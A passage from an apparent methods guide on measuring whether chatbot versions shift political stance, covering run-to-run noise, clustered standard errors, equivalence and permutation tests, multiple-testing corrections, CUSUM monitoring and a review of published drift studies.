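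The results probably differ mainly because Zhou and colleagues analysed each model's score separately, so most of the variation came from differences in problem difficulty. Wang subtracted one model's results from another's, which removes most of that variation and leaves randomness as a larger share of the total. Zhou and colleagues also used a lower temperature, so there was less randomness to average out. Version tracking is closer to Wang's case, but both studies scored answers as right or wrong, so a program should estimate $s$ and $d$ from its own small pilot. Two or three runs per item are enough for a first estimate.

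Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of runs needed, even where a provider allows it. At temperature zero, a model that agrees with a statement in 55 percent of runs would agree every time, and a next version that agrees in 45 percent would disagree every time, so a small shift would look like a complete reversal. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature to zero removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions.

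### Two claims from the same answers

The right-hand column of the table leaves out $d^2$ because it applies to a narrower claim, that the new version answers these 120 items differently from the old one. That claim involves no other items, so the only uncertainty comes from the runs, and the standard error with ten runs is 0.020. The middle column applies to the wider claim that the new version has moved on the political issues the items were sampled from.

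For these items alone, the shift of +0.08 has a 95 percent interval of +0.04 to +0.12, so the answers have almost certainly moved to the right on average. For political issues in general, the interval is −0.03 to +0.19, which is consistent with no change or even a slight move to the left.

Wang argues that the narrow claim is appropriate only when the questions matter in themselves, as they do in a driving test with published questions. A survey might meet this condition if its items are the exact questions on an upcoming ballot. A headline such as "the new model has moved to the right" is a wider claim and requires the larger standard error. That error assumes that the items are roughly a random sample of political questions. Few item banks are, but drawing items at random from a large pool within each topic brings a survey closer to one.

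The value of $d$ is also worth reporting, because opposite shifts that cancel out in the average still increase it. Researchers estimate $d^2$ by subtracting the run-to-run part from the variance of the observed differences, which in the example gives 0.41 − 0.05 = 0.36. As another check on the noise floor, they can do the same calculation on two waves of an unchanged version. The result should be close to zero and may be slightly negative by chance.

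### Why runs are not independent observations

The survey in the example yields 1,200 answers per version, and many statistical programs will accept them as 1,200 separate observations. Treating each pair of runs as independent gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2 + 2s^2}{nK}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.36 + 0.50}{1200}} = 0.027,$$

less than half the correct figure for the wider claim. Adding runs makes the error worse. With 100 runs per item, the false standard error falls to 0.008, while the correct one is still 0.055. A shift of 0.03 would then be three and a half false standard errors from zero and look almost certain. In fact it is about half of a correct one, and could easily come from the choice of items.

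Asking a model about one childcare statement ten times helps measure its stance on that statement but reveals very little about its stance on taxes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that counting the ten answers as if they were about different statements is a hard mistake to spot, because the estimate stays the same and only the margin of error shrinks. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a similar problem in psychology, where researchers treat repeated answers from one model as if they came from different people.

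In Zhou and colleagues' programming data, the pooled margin of error was about half as wide as it should have been for claims about new problems. For claims about the same 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because it counted stable differences in difficulty as noise. With the correct margins, 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking of models were too close to tell apart.

### Items that move together

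The standard error of 0.058 also assumes that the items change independently of one another, which is unlikely if six of them are about childcare. If a new version becomes more favourable to public childcare, all six will probably move. Suppose the 120 items cover 20 topics with six items each, and the true changes of any two items on the same topic have a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$. With $m$ items per topic, the standard error is

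$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho] + 2s^2/K}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 2.5 + 0.05}{120}} = 0.089.$$

This is 1.5 times the figure for independent items. Spreading the 120 items over 40 topics, three per topic, would reduce it to 0.072.

In practice, nobody needs to know $\rho$. Researchers can use clustered standard errors, which Miller adapts from the social sciences:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(D_i - \bar D)\Big)^2},$$

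where $c$ stands for a topic and $\bar D$ for the average change. The formula adds up the deviations within each topic before squaring them, so items that move together add to the error and items that move in opposite directions cancel. Paraphrases and reversed versions of a statement belong in the same cluster as the original. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage but raised it by only 10 percent on another.

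All these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that such methods don't estimate uncertainty adequately with fewer than a few hundred data points. A survey with 120 items and 20 topics is below that threshold.

The bootstrap is a useful check because it doesn't assume a bell curve. A program draws 20 topics at random from the original 20, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the items in each chosen topic along with both versions' answers. It calculates the average change, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. Drawing individual runs instead would give the same false precision as pooling. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is convenient when a score combines several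 formats, weights or linked forms. With only 20 topics, though, the bootstrap interval is still likely to be somewhat too narrow.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. It shuffles the labels that shouldn't matter if nothing has changed, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

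The program shuffles the data differently for each claim. For the claim about these 120 items alone, it pools the ten old and ten new answers to each item and randomly splits them into two groups of ten. For the wider claim, it picks topics at random and reverses the sign of every change within them, since a topic would be as likely to move left as right if there were no general trend. With 20 topics, the signs can form 1,048,576 patterns, few enough for a computer to try them all.

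Both schemes assume that the shuffled units are interchangeable. If all the old version's answers come from Monday and all the new version's from Thursday, a test that shuffles single answers will count any difference between the days as a difference between the versions. When day-to-day noise is large, the program should survey both versions on many days and shuffle whole days.

### Thirty days of chatbot judgments

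*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) is the most detailed record so far of day-to-day noise in political answers. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev surveyed five chatbot configurations through their consumer apps: Mistral's Vibe, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Each configuration scored 40 actions by American presidents since Obama on a scale of −5 (very harmful to the country in the long run) to +5, and 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale of 1 to 5. Two runs a day for 30 days gave 16,500 judgments.

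All 40 actions were in one prompt. Their order changed every day, but both runs on the same day used the same order. The table shows the average difference between two scores for the same action:

| Comparison | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 for Claude and Gemini, 0.55 for Mistral |
| Same chatbot, consecutive days | 0.08 to 0.20 more than on the same day |
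| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62, but about 1.0 for Mistral |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| Opus 5 at its two effort levels, same day | 0.38 |

Except for Mistral, each chatbot differed less from itself after 25 days than from another company's chatbot on the same day. The two Opus settings were the only configurations that differed from each other about as much as each differed from itself, so the survey could hardly distinguish them.

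Vasilyev attributes the jump between consecutive days mostly to the new order of the items, because one more day of news should hardly affect a judgment of something that happened years ago. This is plausible, but the order and the date always changed together. If the apps add the date to their system prompts, the date could have caused part of the jump. Asking the items in two different orders on the same day would have separated the effect of order from that of the date.

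These figures are for single items, and averages vary much less. If a chatbot's two same-day scores for an action differ by 0.3 on average and the errors on different actions are independent, its averages over all 40 actions should differ by only about 0.05. But a chatbot that scores all 40 actions in one reply may be harsher or milder throughout that reply, and then the errors would cancel less. The survey also measured judgments of policies' effects, not positions on a left–right scale, so its figures don't apply directly to stance scores.

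#### Three changes in the services

The month included three episodes in which a chatbot's answers changed although its name stayed the same.

Vasilyev asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff. Sonnet 5 normally answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were 16 percent longer, and it rated the reforms as less important and less controversial. Its scores for presidential actions barely changed. To test whether the differences were due to chance, Vasilyev averaged each day's answers into one value and compared the six days with the 23 on which Sonnet had answered January, leaving out a day with both answers. The test repeated this comparison for all 475,020 ways to choose six of the 29 days. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 gave as large a difference in comment length, and about 4 in 10,000 gave as large a difference in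 the reform scores.

The second change came on 27 September, when Mistral moved the account to a new version of its app. The average size of Mistral's action scores, ignoring the sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, its stated confidence fell by about a point, and its comments became three to four times longer. Confidence was lower and comments were longer on every day after the switch than on any day before it. The average difference between two same-day runs also fell, from 0.66 to 0.46, so a noise floor measured in early September would have been out of date by October.

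In the third episode, which is the hardest to interpret, both Opus 5 settings gave noticeably more neutral answers on five days between 15 and 21 September. The share of actions scored exactly zero rose to 8 percent at lower effort and 14 percent at higher effort, compared with at most 2.5 percent otherwise. The episode ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The model's reported knowledge cutoff and the length of its comments did not change, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

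The six Sonnet days came from the model's own reports about its cutoff, and the Mistral date came from a visible change in the app. But Vasilyev picked out the five Opus days by looking at the scores, and a test that compares days chosen this way with the rest will almost certainly find a difference. If 30 daily scores are pure noise, the lowest five will average about 1.7 standard deviations below the other 25. An ordinary test would measure that gap as three and a half standard errors.

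Vasilyev therefore tested a different split, comparing the nine days before the release of Opus 5.5 with the 21 days from the release onwards. This puts four ordinary days in the first group, which makes the difference harder to detect, but 11 of the 12 measures still differed significantly at the 5 percent level. This is a much better test because the release date is an outside event, though Vasilyev may have thought of using it only after seeing when the episode ended. The 12 measures also overlap heavily, so they aren't 12 separate confirmations.

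All three tests treat the days as interchangeable. In Vasilyev's data, days close together resemble each other slightly more than days far apart, so the exact p-values are probably too small. This hardly matters for Mistral, where the values from the two periods don't overlap on several measures, but it matters more for the weaker results.

The Opus episode could easily have misled a tracking program. A program that surveyed Opus 5 on 21 September and Opus 5.5 a few days later would have used an unusual day as its baseline for the old version. The average size of Opus 5's action scores at the lower effort level was 2.04 during the episode and 2.80 on the other days before the release, a difference about as large as the gap between two companies' chatbots. Repeating the survey ten times on 21 September would only have made an unrepresentative baseline look more reliable.

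### How much change would chance produce?

A program may want to report the typical size of a change instead of its average direction. Ignoring the signs keeps moves to the left and right from cancelling, but even an unchanged model will then score above zero because its answers vary between runs. With six items per topic, ten runs and $s = 0.5$, two waves of the same version would differ by about 0.07 on a typical topic. Researchers need that figure to interpret an average topic shift of 0.10.

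*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) estimated such a baseline by simulation. It tested three successive generations of four open-weight model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety. Each benchmark had 200 items and three prompt templates. Comparing each generation with the next gave 40 changes in score, two for each model line on each benchmark. Their average size was 8.00 percentage points, and 47.5 percent were declines.

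For the simulation, Fan and colleagues assumed that all three generations of a line had the same chance of answering correctly on a given benchmark and template. They drew random results at that rate, calculated the 40 changes, and repeated this 5,000 times. The average change was 2.22 points, and only one simulation in a thousand exceeded 3.30. A rough calculation gives a similar result. A score of about 50 percent on 600 independent answers has a standard error of 2.0 points, so two such scores differ by 2.3 points on average.

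The observed changes were therefore 3.6 times as large as the simulated ones, but Fan and colleagues decline to call this a significance test because the simulation wrongly treats all the answers as independent. Every generation answered the same items, which makes real comparisons less noisy than the simulated ones, but the three templates put the same items to the same model, which makes them noisier. The researchers had saved only the totals, not the answers to each item, so they couldn't work out which effect was larger. The middle generation of each line also counts in two changes, so the 40 changes aren't independent either.

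The templates alone are unlikely to explain the result. If all three templates had always produced the same answers, each score would rest on 200 independent answers instead of 600, and the simulated average would rise to about 3.8 points, still less than half of 8.00. The models also always chose their most likely token and ran on fixed software, so testing one generation twice should have given nearly the same score. The generations almost certainly performed differently on these 200-item sets. It is less clear how far this holds for other items from the same benchmarks, because the study did not measure that uncertainty.

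None of the five benchmarks is a political survey, and each question has an answer counted as correct. A tracking program therefore can't use the 8.00 points to estimate how much political stances usually change between versions, or use the 2.22 points as its noise floor. The method still applies, and a program that keeps every answer can improve on it by shuffling real answers between versions within each item instead of simulating them.

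## Deciding when a difference counts as a change

Researchers who have measured a survey's noise still need a rule for when to call a difference a change. They usually use statistical significance, reporting a change if the 95 percent interval around a shift excludes zero and no change otherwise. This rule leads to errors in both large and small surveys.

In the earlier example, 100 runs per item brought the standard error for a fixed set of 120 items down to 0.006. A shift of 0.02 would then be highly significant, although it is only half a percent of the scale. Nearly any new training will alter a model's answers a little, so a large enough survey will find a "change" in almost every release. But with only 20 items, the standard error for political issues in general is 0.14, and the survey would miss a real shift of 0.25 more often than not. A developer could therefore get a result of "no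 significant change" by asking few questions.

Both problems come from comparing the shift with zero. Researchers can instead compare it with the smallest change of interest, a threshold they set in advance, and treat any smaller shift as unimportant.

### Choosing the threshold

One way to judge the size of a shift is to compare it with the gap between political parties. Across 30 questions about political values, Pew Research Center (2019) found an average gap of 39 percentage points between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who took the same position. If a left-wing answer scores −1 and a right-wing one +1, that gap equals 0.78 on the stance scale, so a shift of 0.15 is about a fifth of the distance between the parties. The survey also found average gaps of 10 points (0.20 on the scale) between college graduates and other adults and 6 points (0.12) between men and women.

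Most readers will understand "a fifth of the way from one party to the other", but the choice of a fifth is arbitrary. The gap between the parties has also more than doubled since 1994, so a threshold defined as a fifth of it would have more than doubled too. Each party's supporters also hold a range of views, so neither party is a clear point on a line. *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) sorted 10,357 American adults into nine groups by their political values. About 15 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican were in groups to the left of centre, and a similar share of Democrats were in groups to the right. A program that uses the party gap as its measure should put its own survey items to supporters of both parties and keep the first year's gap as the standard.

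Another option is to compare a model's shift with the gaps between rival models. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write essays, speeches and other texts about 107 Swedish policy proposals. They scored each text from −2 (against the proposal) to +2 (for it). A model's position on a proposal differed from the other models' by 0.24 to 0.43 points on average, depending on the model. The most distant pair, OpenAI's GPT Chat Latest and xAI's Grok 4.3, differed by 0.57. A new version that differed that much from its predecessor would affect users about as much as switching to another company's chatbot.

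These figures ignore the direction of each difference. Two models could differ by 0.40 on every proposal and still have the same left–right average, so the figures help in judging the typical size of item changes but not an average shift. A threshold based on gaps between models also depends on which models are on the market. It would shrink towards zero if rival models became nearly identical, and a single outlier would raise it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses this kind of threshold for a non-political measure. It chooses 5 percentage points because the gaps between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the analysis with thresholds of 3 and 7.

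In principle, the most relevant measure of a difference is its effect on readers. Bruinsma and colleagues cite evidence that slanted AI suggestions can shift users' political attitudes, sometimes without their noticing. Researchers could show people answers with different stance scores and set the threshold for a change at the smallest difference in scores that shifts their opinions by an agreed amount.

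A cheaper experiment would measure what readers notice. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, describes a study in which people filled in a mood questionnaire twice, several days apart. The scores of those who said their mood had changed "a little" had moved by 0.26 to 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers could show people answers from two versions and ask whether one is a little further left. The mood figures don't apply to politics, even though both scales span four points. Noticing may also be the wrong standard, because a slant too slight for a reader to notice could still matter if millions read it. Experiments on readers are also expensive, and a result for one topic or answer length may not hold for another.

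Until someone runs such experiments, the party gap is probably the best starting point, and the examples below use a threshold of 0.15. Researchers have to publish whatever threshold they choose before the survey wave, because anyone who picks it after seeing the data can make it wide enough to count the result as no change. In their study of judge models, Zhang and Yang calculated afterwards how wide a margin each null result would have needed to count as equivalent. They stress that such margins rule out larger effects but do not establish equivalence.

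### Four verdicts

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the shift is at least as large as the threshold, and the data have to rule this out. The standard method, which Lakens (2017) explains in a primer, uses two one-sided tests. If $D$ is the observed shift and $m$ the threshold, the program calls two versions equivalent when

$$\frac{D + m}{\text{SE}} > 1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{D - m}{\text{SE}} < -1.645.$$

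The first test rules out a move of $m$ or more to the left, and the second rules out such a move to the right. Both tests pass exactly when the whole 90 percent interval lies between $-m$ and $+m$. Each test has a 5 percent error rate, and the program doesn't need to correct for running two tests because both have to pass.

Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, add a test for shifts larger than the threshold. A shift passes only if its whole 95 percent interval lies beyond the threshold. The interval is wider because a program could mistake a trivial shift for a large one in either direction.

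The table applies these rules with a threshold of 0.15 and a standard error of 0.059, roughly what 120 independent items and ten runs would give:

| Shift | 90% interval | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.30 | +0.203 to +0.397 | +0.184 to +0.416 | A change larger than the threshold |
| +0.20 | +0.103 to +0.297 | +0.084 to +0.316 | A change whose importance is uncertain |
| +0.10 | +0.003 to +0.197 | −0.016 to +0.216 | Undetermined |
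| +0.05 | −0.047 to +0.147 | −0.066 to +0.166 | Equivalent to no change |

The shift of +0.20 is the easiest to misread. It is significantly different from zero and fails the equivalence test, but as Isager and Fitzgerald point out, these two results together do not show that a change is large. The true shift could be 0.09, well below the threshold.

With a shift of +0.10, the data are compatible with both no change and a change that matters, so a report of "no change" would be wrong. The verdict on +0.05 means only that any shift is probably smaller than 0.15, and it passes narrowly. If items within each of 20 topics tend to move together, the program should use slightly wider intervals, which would put the upper end at 0.152, just above 0.15.

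A more precise survey can produce a fifth verdict, that the change is real but smaller than the threshold. For example, with a standard error of 0.03, a shift of +0.08 has a 95 percent interval of +0.02 to +0.14.

Moving the threshold changes some of the verdicts. At 0.20, the shift of +0.10 would count as equivalent, and the shift of +0.30 would become a change of uncertain importance. At 0.10, the shift of +0.05 would be undetermined. A program can publish the verdicts at a stricter and a looser threshold, as long as it states which one is the main one.

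### What the survey is able to detect

Researchers should calculate before the first wave which shifts their survey could find. A survey has 80 percent power for a shift if it would find a significant difference in four out of five repetitions. The smallest such shift is about 2.8 standard errors:

$$2.8 \times 0.059 = 0.165.$$

The survey can therefore usually distinguish a shift of a little over 0.16 from zero. But for the survey to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a shift exceeds the threshold of 0.15, the true shift would have to be about 0.15 + 0.165, or 0.32.

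The survey may also fail to recognize an unchanged version. To pass the equivalence test, the observed shift has to lie within 0.053 of zero, which happens only 63 percent of the time if nothing has changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the number of items an equivalence test needs for 80 percent power:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2,$$

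where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences between items, here about 0.65. The result is roughly 115 items, so 120 would seem to be enough. But the formula is too optimistic for an unchanged version, because chance can push the observed shift out of the range on either side. It really gives about 60 percent power. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the requirement to about 160 items. If the true shift is 0.05, the survey needs about 260, and the number grows without limit as the true shift approaches the threshold.

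Items that move together raise the standard error further, to 0.089 in the earlier example with 20 topics. An unchanged version would then pass the equivalence test only about 3 percent of the time. Such a program needs more topics or a larger threshold. Otherwise, most of its verdicts will be "undetermined".

The sales company in Isager and Fitzgerald's main example responds to an inconclusive result by collecting data until it reaches a conclusion. A tracking program should not do this without a correction, because every extra test is another chance for a false alarm. Testing once, doubling the data and testing again raises the false alarm rate from 5 to about 8 percent. Researchers who plan for two tests can keep the rate at 5 percent by requiring a p-value below about 0.029 at each.

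### Testing 288 times a year

Suppose a program tracks 12 topics in six model lines, each with four releases a year. It makes 12 × 6 × 4 = 288 comparisons a year. Even if no model changed, about 14 of these would be significant at the 5 percent level, which is more than one false finding of political drift a month.

The simplest way to limit false alarms is to publish a plan before the wave that names one main outcome, such as the average shift on all the items that both versions answer. This leaves 24 main tests a year and about one false alarm. Shifts in opposite directions on different topics can cancel out in that average, so the program still needs to test the topics separately.

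For these secondary tests, it can control the false discovery rate, the share of reported changes that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Barmettler used to compare models' answers across four languages. Researchers sort the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,q,$$

where $i$ is its place in the order and $q$ the false discovery rate they accept. They report that result and all those before it. With 288 tests and $q = 0.05$, the twentieth-smallest p-value has to be no larger than 0.0035. If exactly 20 results pass, about one of them should be false on average. Without the correction, a program might have reported 30 changes, almost half of them false. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of correlated ones, and it describes the long run, not any single list.

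A Holm correction is stricter than controlling the false discovery rate, because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. With 288 p-values, the smallest would have to be below 0.00017. Bruinsma and colleagues used this correction when they compared their six models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were the closest party to every model, but no difference between two parties' distances from a model remained significant. The Social Democrats were only about 0.002 points closer to Grok than the conservative Moderates were. The Holm correction suits serious public accusations, while the false discovery rate is better for choosing topics to examine more closely.

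Survey programs can't wait until the end of the year to correct all of that year's tests together. If they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the 12 topics tested for each release, about one in 20 unchanged releases will still produce a false alarm, or roughly one a year across 24 releases.

Any change that passes these tests needs to be confirmed by surveying both versions again, on different days from the first wave. The new runs will reveal whether the change was due to sampling chance or unusual days, such as the five on which Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral answers. Repeating the same items will not reveal whether the change was due to the choice of items, so the second survey should include new ones if the claim is about political issues in general.

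The second survey also gives a better estimate of the size of the change. Suppose the true shift is 0.10 to the right and the standard error is 0.059. An observed rightward shift must exceed 0.116 to be significant, so any that passes the test will be an overestimate. The program should publish both estimates but judge the size of the change only from the second survey's data.

### Small steps in the same direction

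A program that compares each release only with the one before can miss a large change. Suppose a model moves 0.08 to the right in each of six releases. With a standard error of 0.059, a typical comparison gives a 95 percent interval of −0.04 to +0.20, so the verdict is "undetermined". After six releases, the model has moved 0.48, more than three times the threshold.

A more precise survey can still miss gradual drift. With a standard error of 0.03, each step of 0.08 would typically pass the equivalence test, and the program would report no meaningful change six times in a row. Zhang and Yang similarly warn that their results do not rule out a slow build-up of small effects over repeated rounds.

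The program should therefore compare each release with a fixed reference version as well as its predecessor. The second release will be about 0.16 from the reference, which is enough to tell apart from zero if the standard error stays at 0.059. Under the same assumption, the fourth will be 0.32 away, enough for the verdict "larger than the threshold". The standard error may grow, however, because differences between versions further apart probably vary more from item to item.

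The natural reference for each model line is the first version that the program surveyed in full. Once the provider withdraws that version, researchers can compare later ones only with its stored answers. Researchers should also survey the same open-weight model on their own computers in every wave. Its weights and software stay the same, so if its scores drift, the program's code or scoring has probably changed.

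### Control charts for daily series

Between releases, a program can put a short set of items to a model every day to catch unannounced changes in an alias or a consumer app. A CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") adds up small deviations that would not stand out on any single day. Researchers first express each day's score $x_t$ as a distance from the baseline average $\mu_0$ in standard deviations, $y_t = (x_t - \mu_0)/\sigma_0$. They then keep two running totals, one for moves to the right and one for moves to the left:

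$$C^+_t = \max(0,\; C^+_{t-1} + y_t - k), \qquad C^-_t = \max(0,\; C^-_{t-1} - y_t - k).$$

The chart raises an alarm when either total exceeds a limit $h$. Researchers usually set $k$ to half the shift they want to detect, and common choices are $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

Suppose the baseline is −0.50 with a daily standard deviation of 0.05, and the model moves to −0.45. Daily scores now average one standard deviation above the baseline, so the first total grows by an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per day and reaches 5 after about ten days. Without a shift, subtracting $k$ each day keeps bringing both totals back to zero.

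*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control, compares this chart with a simpler one that raises an alarm whenever a single value is more than three standard deviations from the baseline:

| True shift, in standard deviations | Average days to an alarm, CUSUM | Average days to an alarm, single values |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
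| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The simpler chart detects large shifts slightly faster, so a program can run both. But repeated testing is again a problem. With one CUSUM chart for each of six model lines, a false alarm will occur about every 78 days, and with a chart for each of 12 topics in every line, about once a week.

These waiting times assume that results from different days are independent and that researchers know the true baseline. In Vasilyev's 30-day survey, results from neighbouring days resembled each other slightly, which would make false alarms more frequent. A program should therefore use several weeks of its own data to set the limit.

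The baseline also has to stay fixed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used a running average and standard deviation over 100 samples in its hourly monitoring. This works for sudden jumps, but a slow drift would gradually shift the running average and could go undetected. An alarm on either kind of chart should lead to a full survey wave, because a few items a day don't provide enough data to decide whether the model's stances have changed.

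### Testing the monitor

A survey team can test its whole method on cases where it already knows whether the model changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* tests its detector this way, by counting false alarms and missed changes on models that the researchers had altered by different amounts.

The first test compares a model version with itself. Researchers survey one snapshot twice, label the results "old" and "new", and run the full analysis without telling the analysts that the versions are identical. Out of 100 such comparisons, about five should be significant at the 5 percent level, and practically none should be classified as "larger than the threshold". Ten or more would be significant by chance only about 3 percent of the time, so that many would suggest that the program's standard errors are too small. Using an open-weight model makes the test affordable, but a few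 comparisons should use commercial models.

The second test needs a model that has really changed in a known direction. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) show in *Value Drifts* how to make one and how stances shift during post-training. They trained four small Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during training. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

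The first stage, training on example responses, changed the models' stances quickly. When Llama-3-3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutrality barely changed, but support for immigration rose by 0.15. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them particular values.

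Bhatia and colleagues classified an answer as neutral if it avoided taking a stance. In a sample of WildChat's neutral conversations, 62 percent were refusals, so much of the apparent move to neutrality may have been a rise in refusals.

According to the paper, the second stage, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had little effect on the model's stances when it used standard datasets. However, one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. The researchers say the effects were generally small because the two answers in a standard pair usually take similar stances.

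To test this, they built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it, so that they could train a model in either direction by choosing which answer to label as preferred. The result depended heavily on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised Llama-3-3B's probability of opposing abortion by 0.90 when training favored opposition, and raised its support by 0.84 when training favored support. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point, hardly changed the model's stance on abortion.

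A tracking program can use the published data and code to train its own test models. It should first check that the training worked, because even DPO failed on one topic, racism, where training towards support slightly reduced support. Shifts as large as those on abortion are also too easy to detect. If support scores −1 and opposition +1, the first abortion shift is 0.95 on the stance scale, more than six times the threshold.

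A harder test uses copies saved early in training, when the shift is still small. If the standard error is 0.059, the program should find a true shift of 0.08 significant in about 27 percent of surveys, a shift of 0.165 in 80 percent and a shift of 0.30 in nearly all. Each survey should draw a different random set of items so that the results don't depend on a single selection. Another useful test is to train one copy only to refuse more often, which the program should report as a change in engagement, not stance.

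These were small models, and commercial post-training is more complicated. Researchers can't retrain most commercial models, but they can add a system prompt that asks for moderately conservative answers and check whether the survey detects the change.

### The decision procedure

Before the wave, the program publishes its threshold, main outcome, formats, scoring rules and correction for repeated testing. After the wave, it works through these steps in order:

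1. Check the identity of both versions, including the model names returned, the route, the system prompt and the settings. If the conditions differ, run an overlap wave before going any further.
2. Compare the two surveys of an unchanged version. If they differ by more than the calculation predicts, spread the runs over more days and repeat the wave.
3. Compare the engagement rates and read a sample of the refusals. Base the stance comparison on the items that both versions answered, and report the bounds for the rest.
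4. Calculate the shift separately in each format, and have human coders check the scoring for both versions. If the shift appears in only one format, report a change in the reaction to that format and stop short of a general verdict.
5. Compare the shifts on public and held-out items. If the public items have clearly moved more, report possible contamination and base the verdict on the held-out items, with their larger standard error.
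6. Calculate the main outcome with its 90 and 95 percent intervals, first against the predecessor and then against the fixed reference version. Read each verdict from the position of the intervals relative to zero and the threshold.
7. Test the individual topics, controlling the false discovery rate, and read the raw answers behind every topic that passes.
8. Repeat the survey on other days, with some unused items, for every change that the program intends to announce. If the change does not reappear, publish it as unconfirmed.
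9. Publish the verdict with the threshold, both intervals, the number of tests and the results of the earlier checks. If the verdict is "undetermined", the headline should say so.

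## Published claims of political drift, tested against the design

Researchers comparing versions of the same chatbot have reached conflicting conclusions. Two teams report that newer OpenAI models moved to the right. A third placed the newest OpenAI model it tested furthest to the left, and a Washington think tank found no meaningful change in most chatbots.

None of these studies followed the full procedure described in the previous section, but six of its requirements are easy to check: whether the researchers pinned each version to a fixed snapshot, asked every version the same items, held out some items, separated refusals from stances, tried several formats, and calculated errors over items as well as runs.

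### Milder answers from GPT-4

The earliest of these comparisons is now mostly of historical interest, but its data help to explain later results. Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, used the March 2023 snapshots of both models. They gave each one the Political Compass Test 100 times and told it to pick one of the four answers without explaining. Scores run from −10 to +10, with lower numbers further left or more libertarian:

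| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic score | −6.59 | −5.40 | +1.19 |
| Social score | −6.07 | −4.73 | +1.34 |
| Share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers | 31% | 3% | |

Both shifts were highly significant. On the economic axis, a randomly chosen GPT-4 run had about a 91 percent chance of scoring further right than a randomly chosen GPT-3.5 run. Weber and colleagues nevertheless call the reduction in bias negligible, without setting a threshold for that term. A shift of 1.19 is 6 percent of the scale. On a scale from −2 to +2, it would be 0.24, which exceeds the threshold of 0.15 used in the previous section.

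The last row of the table may explain the other two. Levy Yeyati and colleagues print the weights that researchers use to score the Compass. By those weights, a model that gives the left-wing answer to all 18 economic items scores −6.0 if it only ever chooses "agree" or "disagree", and −10.0 if it always chooses the "strongly" options. The strength of the answers is therefore worth four points even if no answer changes sides. If the share of strong answers falls from 31 to 3 percent, such a model moves to the right by

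$$0.28 \times 4.0 = 1.12,$$

which is close to the observed 1.19. The same calculation for the social axis gives 1.26, and the observed shift was 1.34.

This is only a rough check. Neither model gave the left-wing answer every time, and the published shares of strong answers seem to include runs in which the models played political roles. Weber and colleagues have published the answers, so someone could do the exact calculation. But their personality questionnaire, which had nothing to do with politics, supports the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 chose the end options for 29 percent of its items and GPT-4 for almost none. GPT-4 probably avoided strong options in general, which is a reaction to the answer format and weak evidence about its politics.

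Their significance tests also account only for variation between runs. The published standard deviations give a standard error of about 0.09 for the economic shift across runs. If the 18 items' contributions to the shift had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the standard error for economic questions in general would be 0.15 × √18 = 0.64, and the 95 percent interval would include zero.

Weber and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. They acknowledge that the Compass's validity is disputed but argue that no generally accepted alternative exists. They recommend repeating the study with rephrased items.

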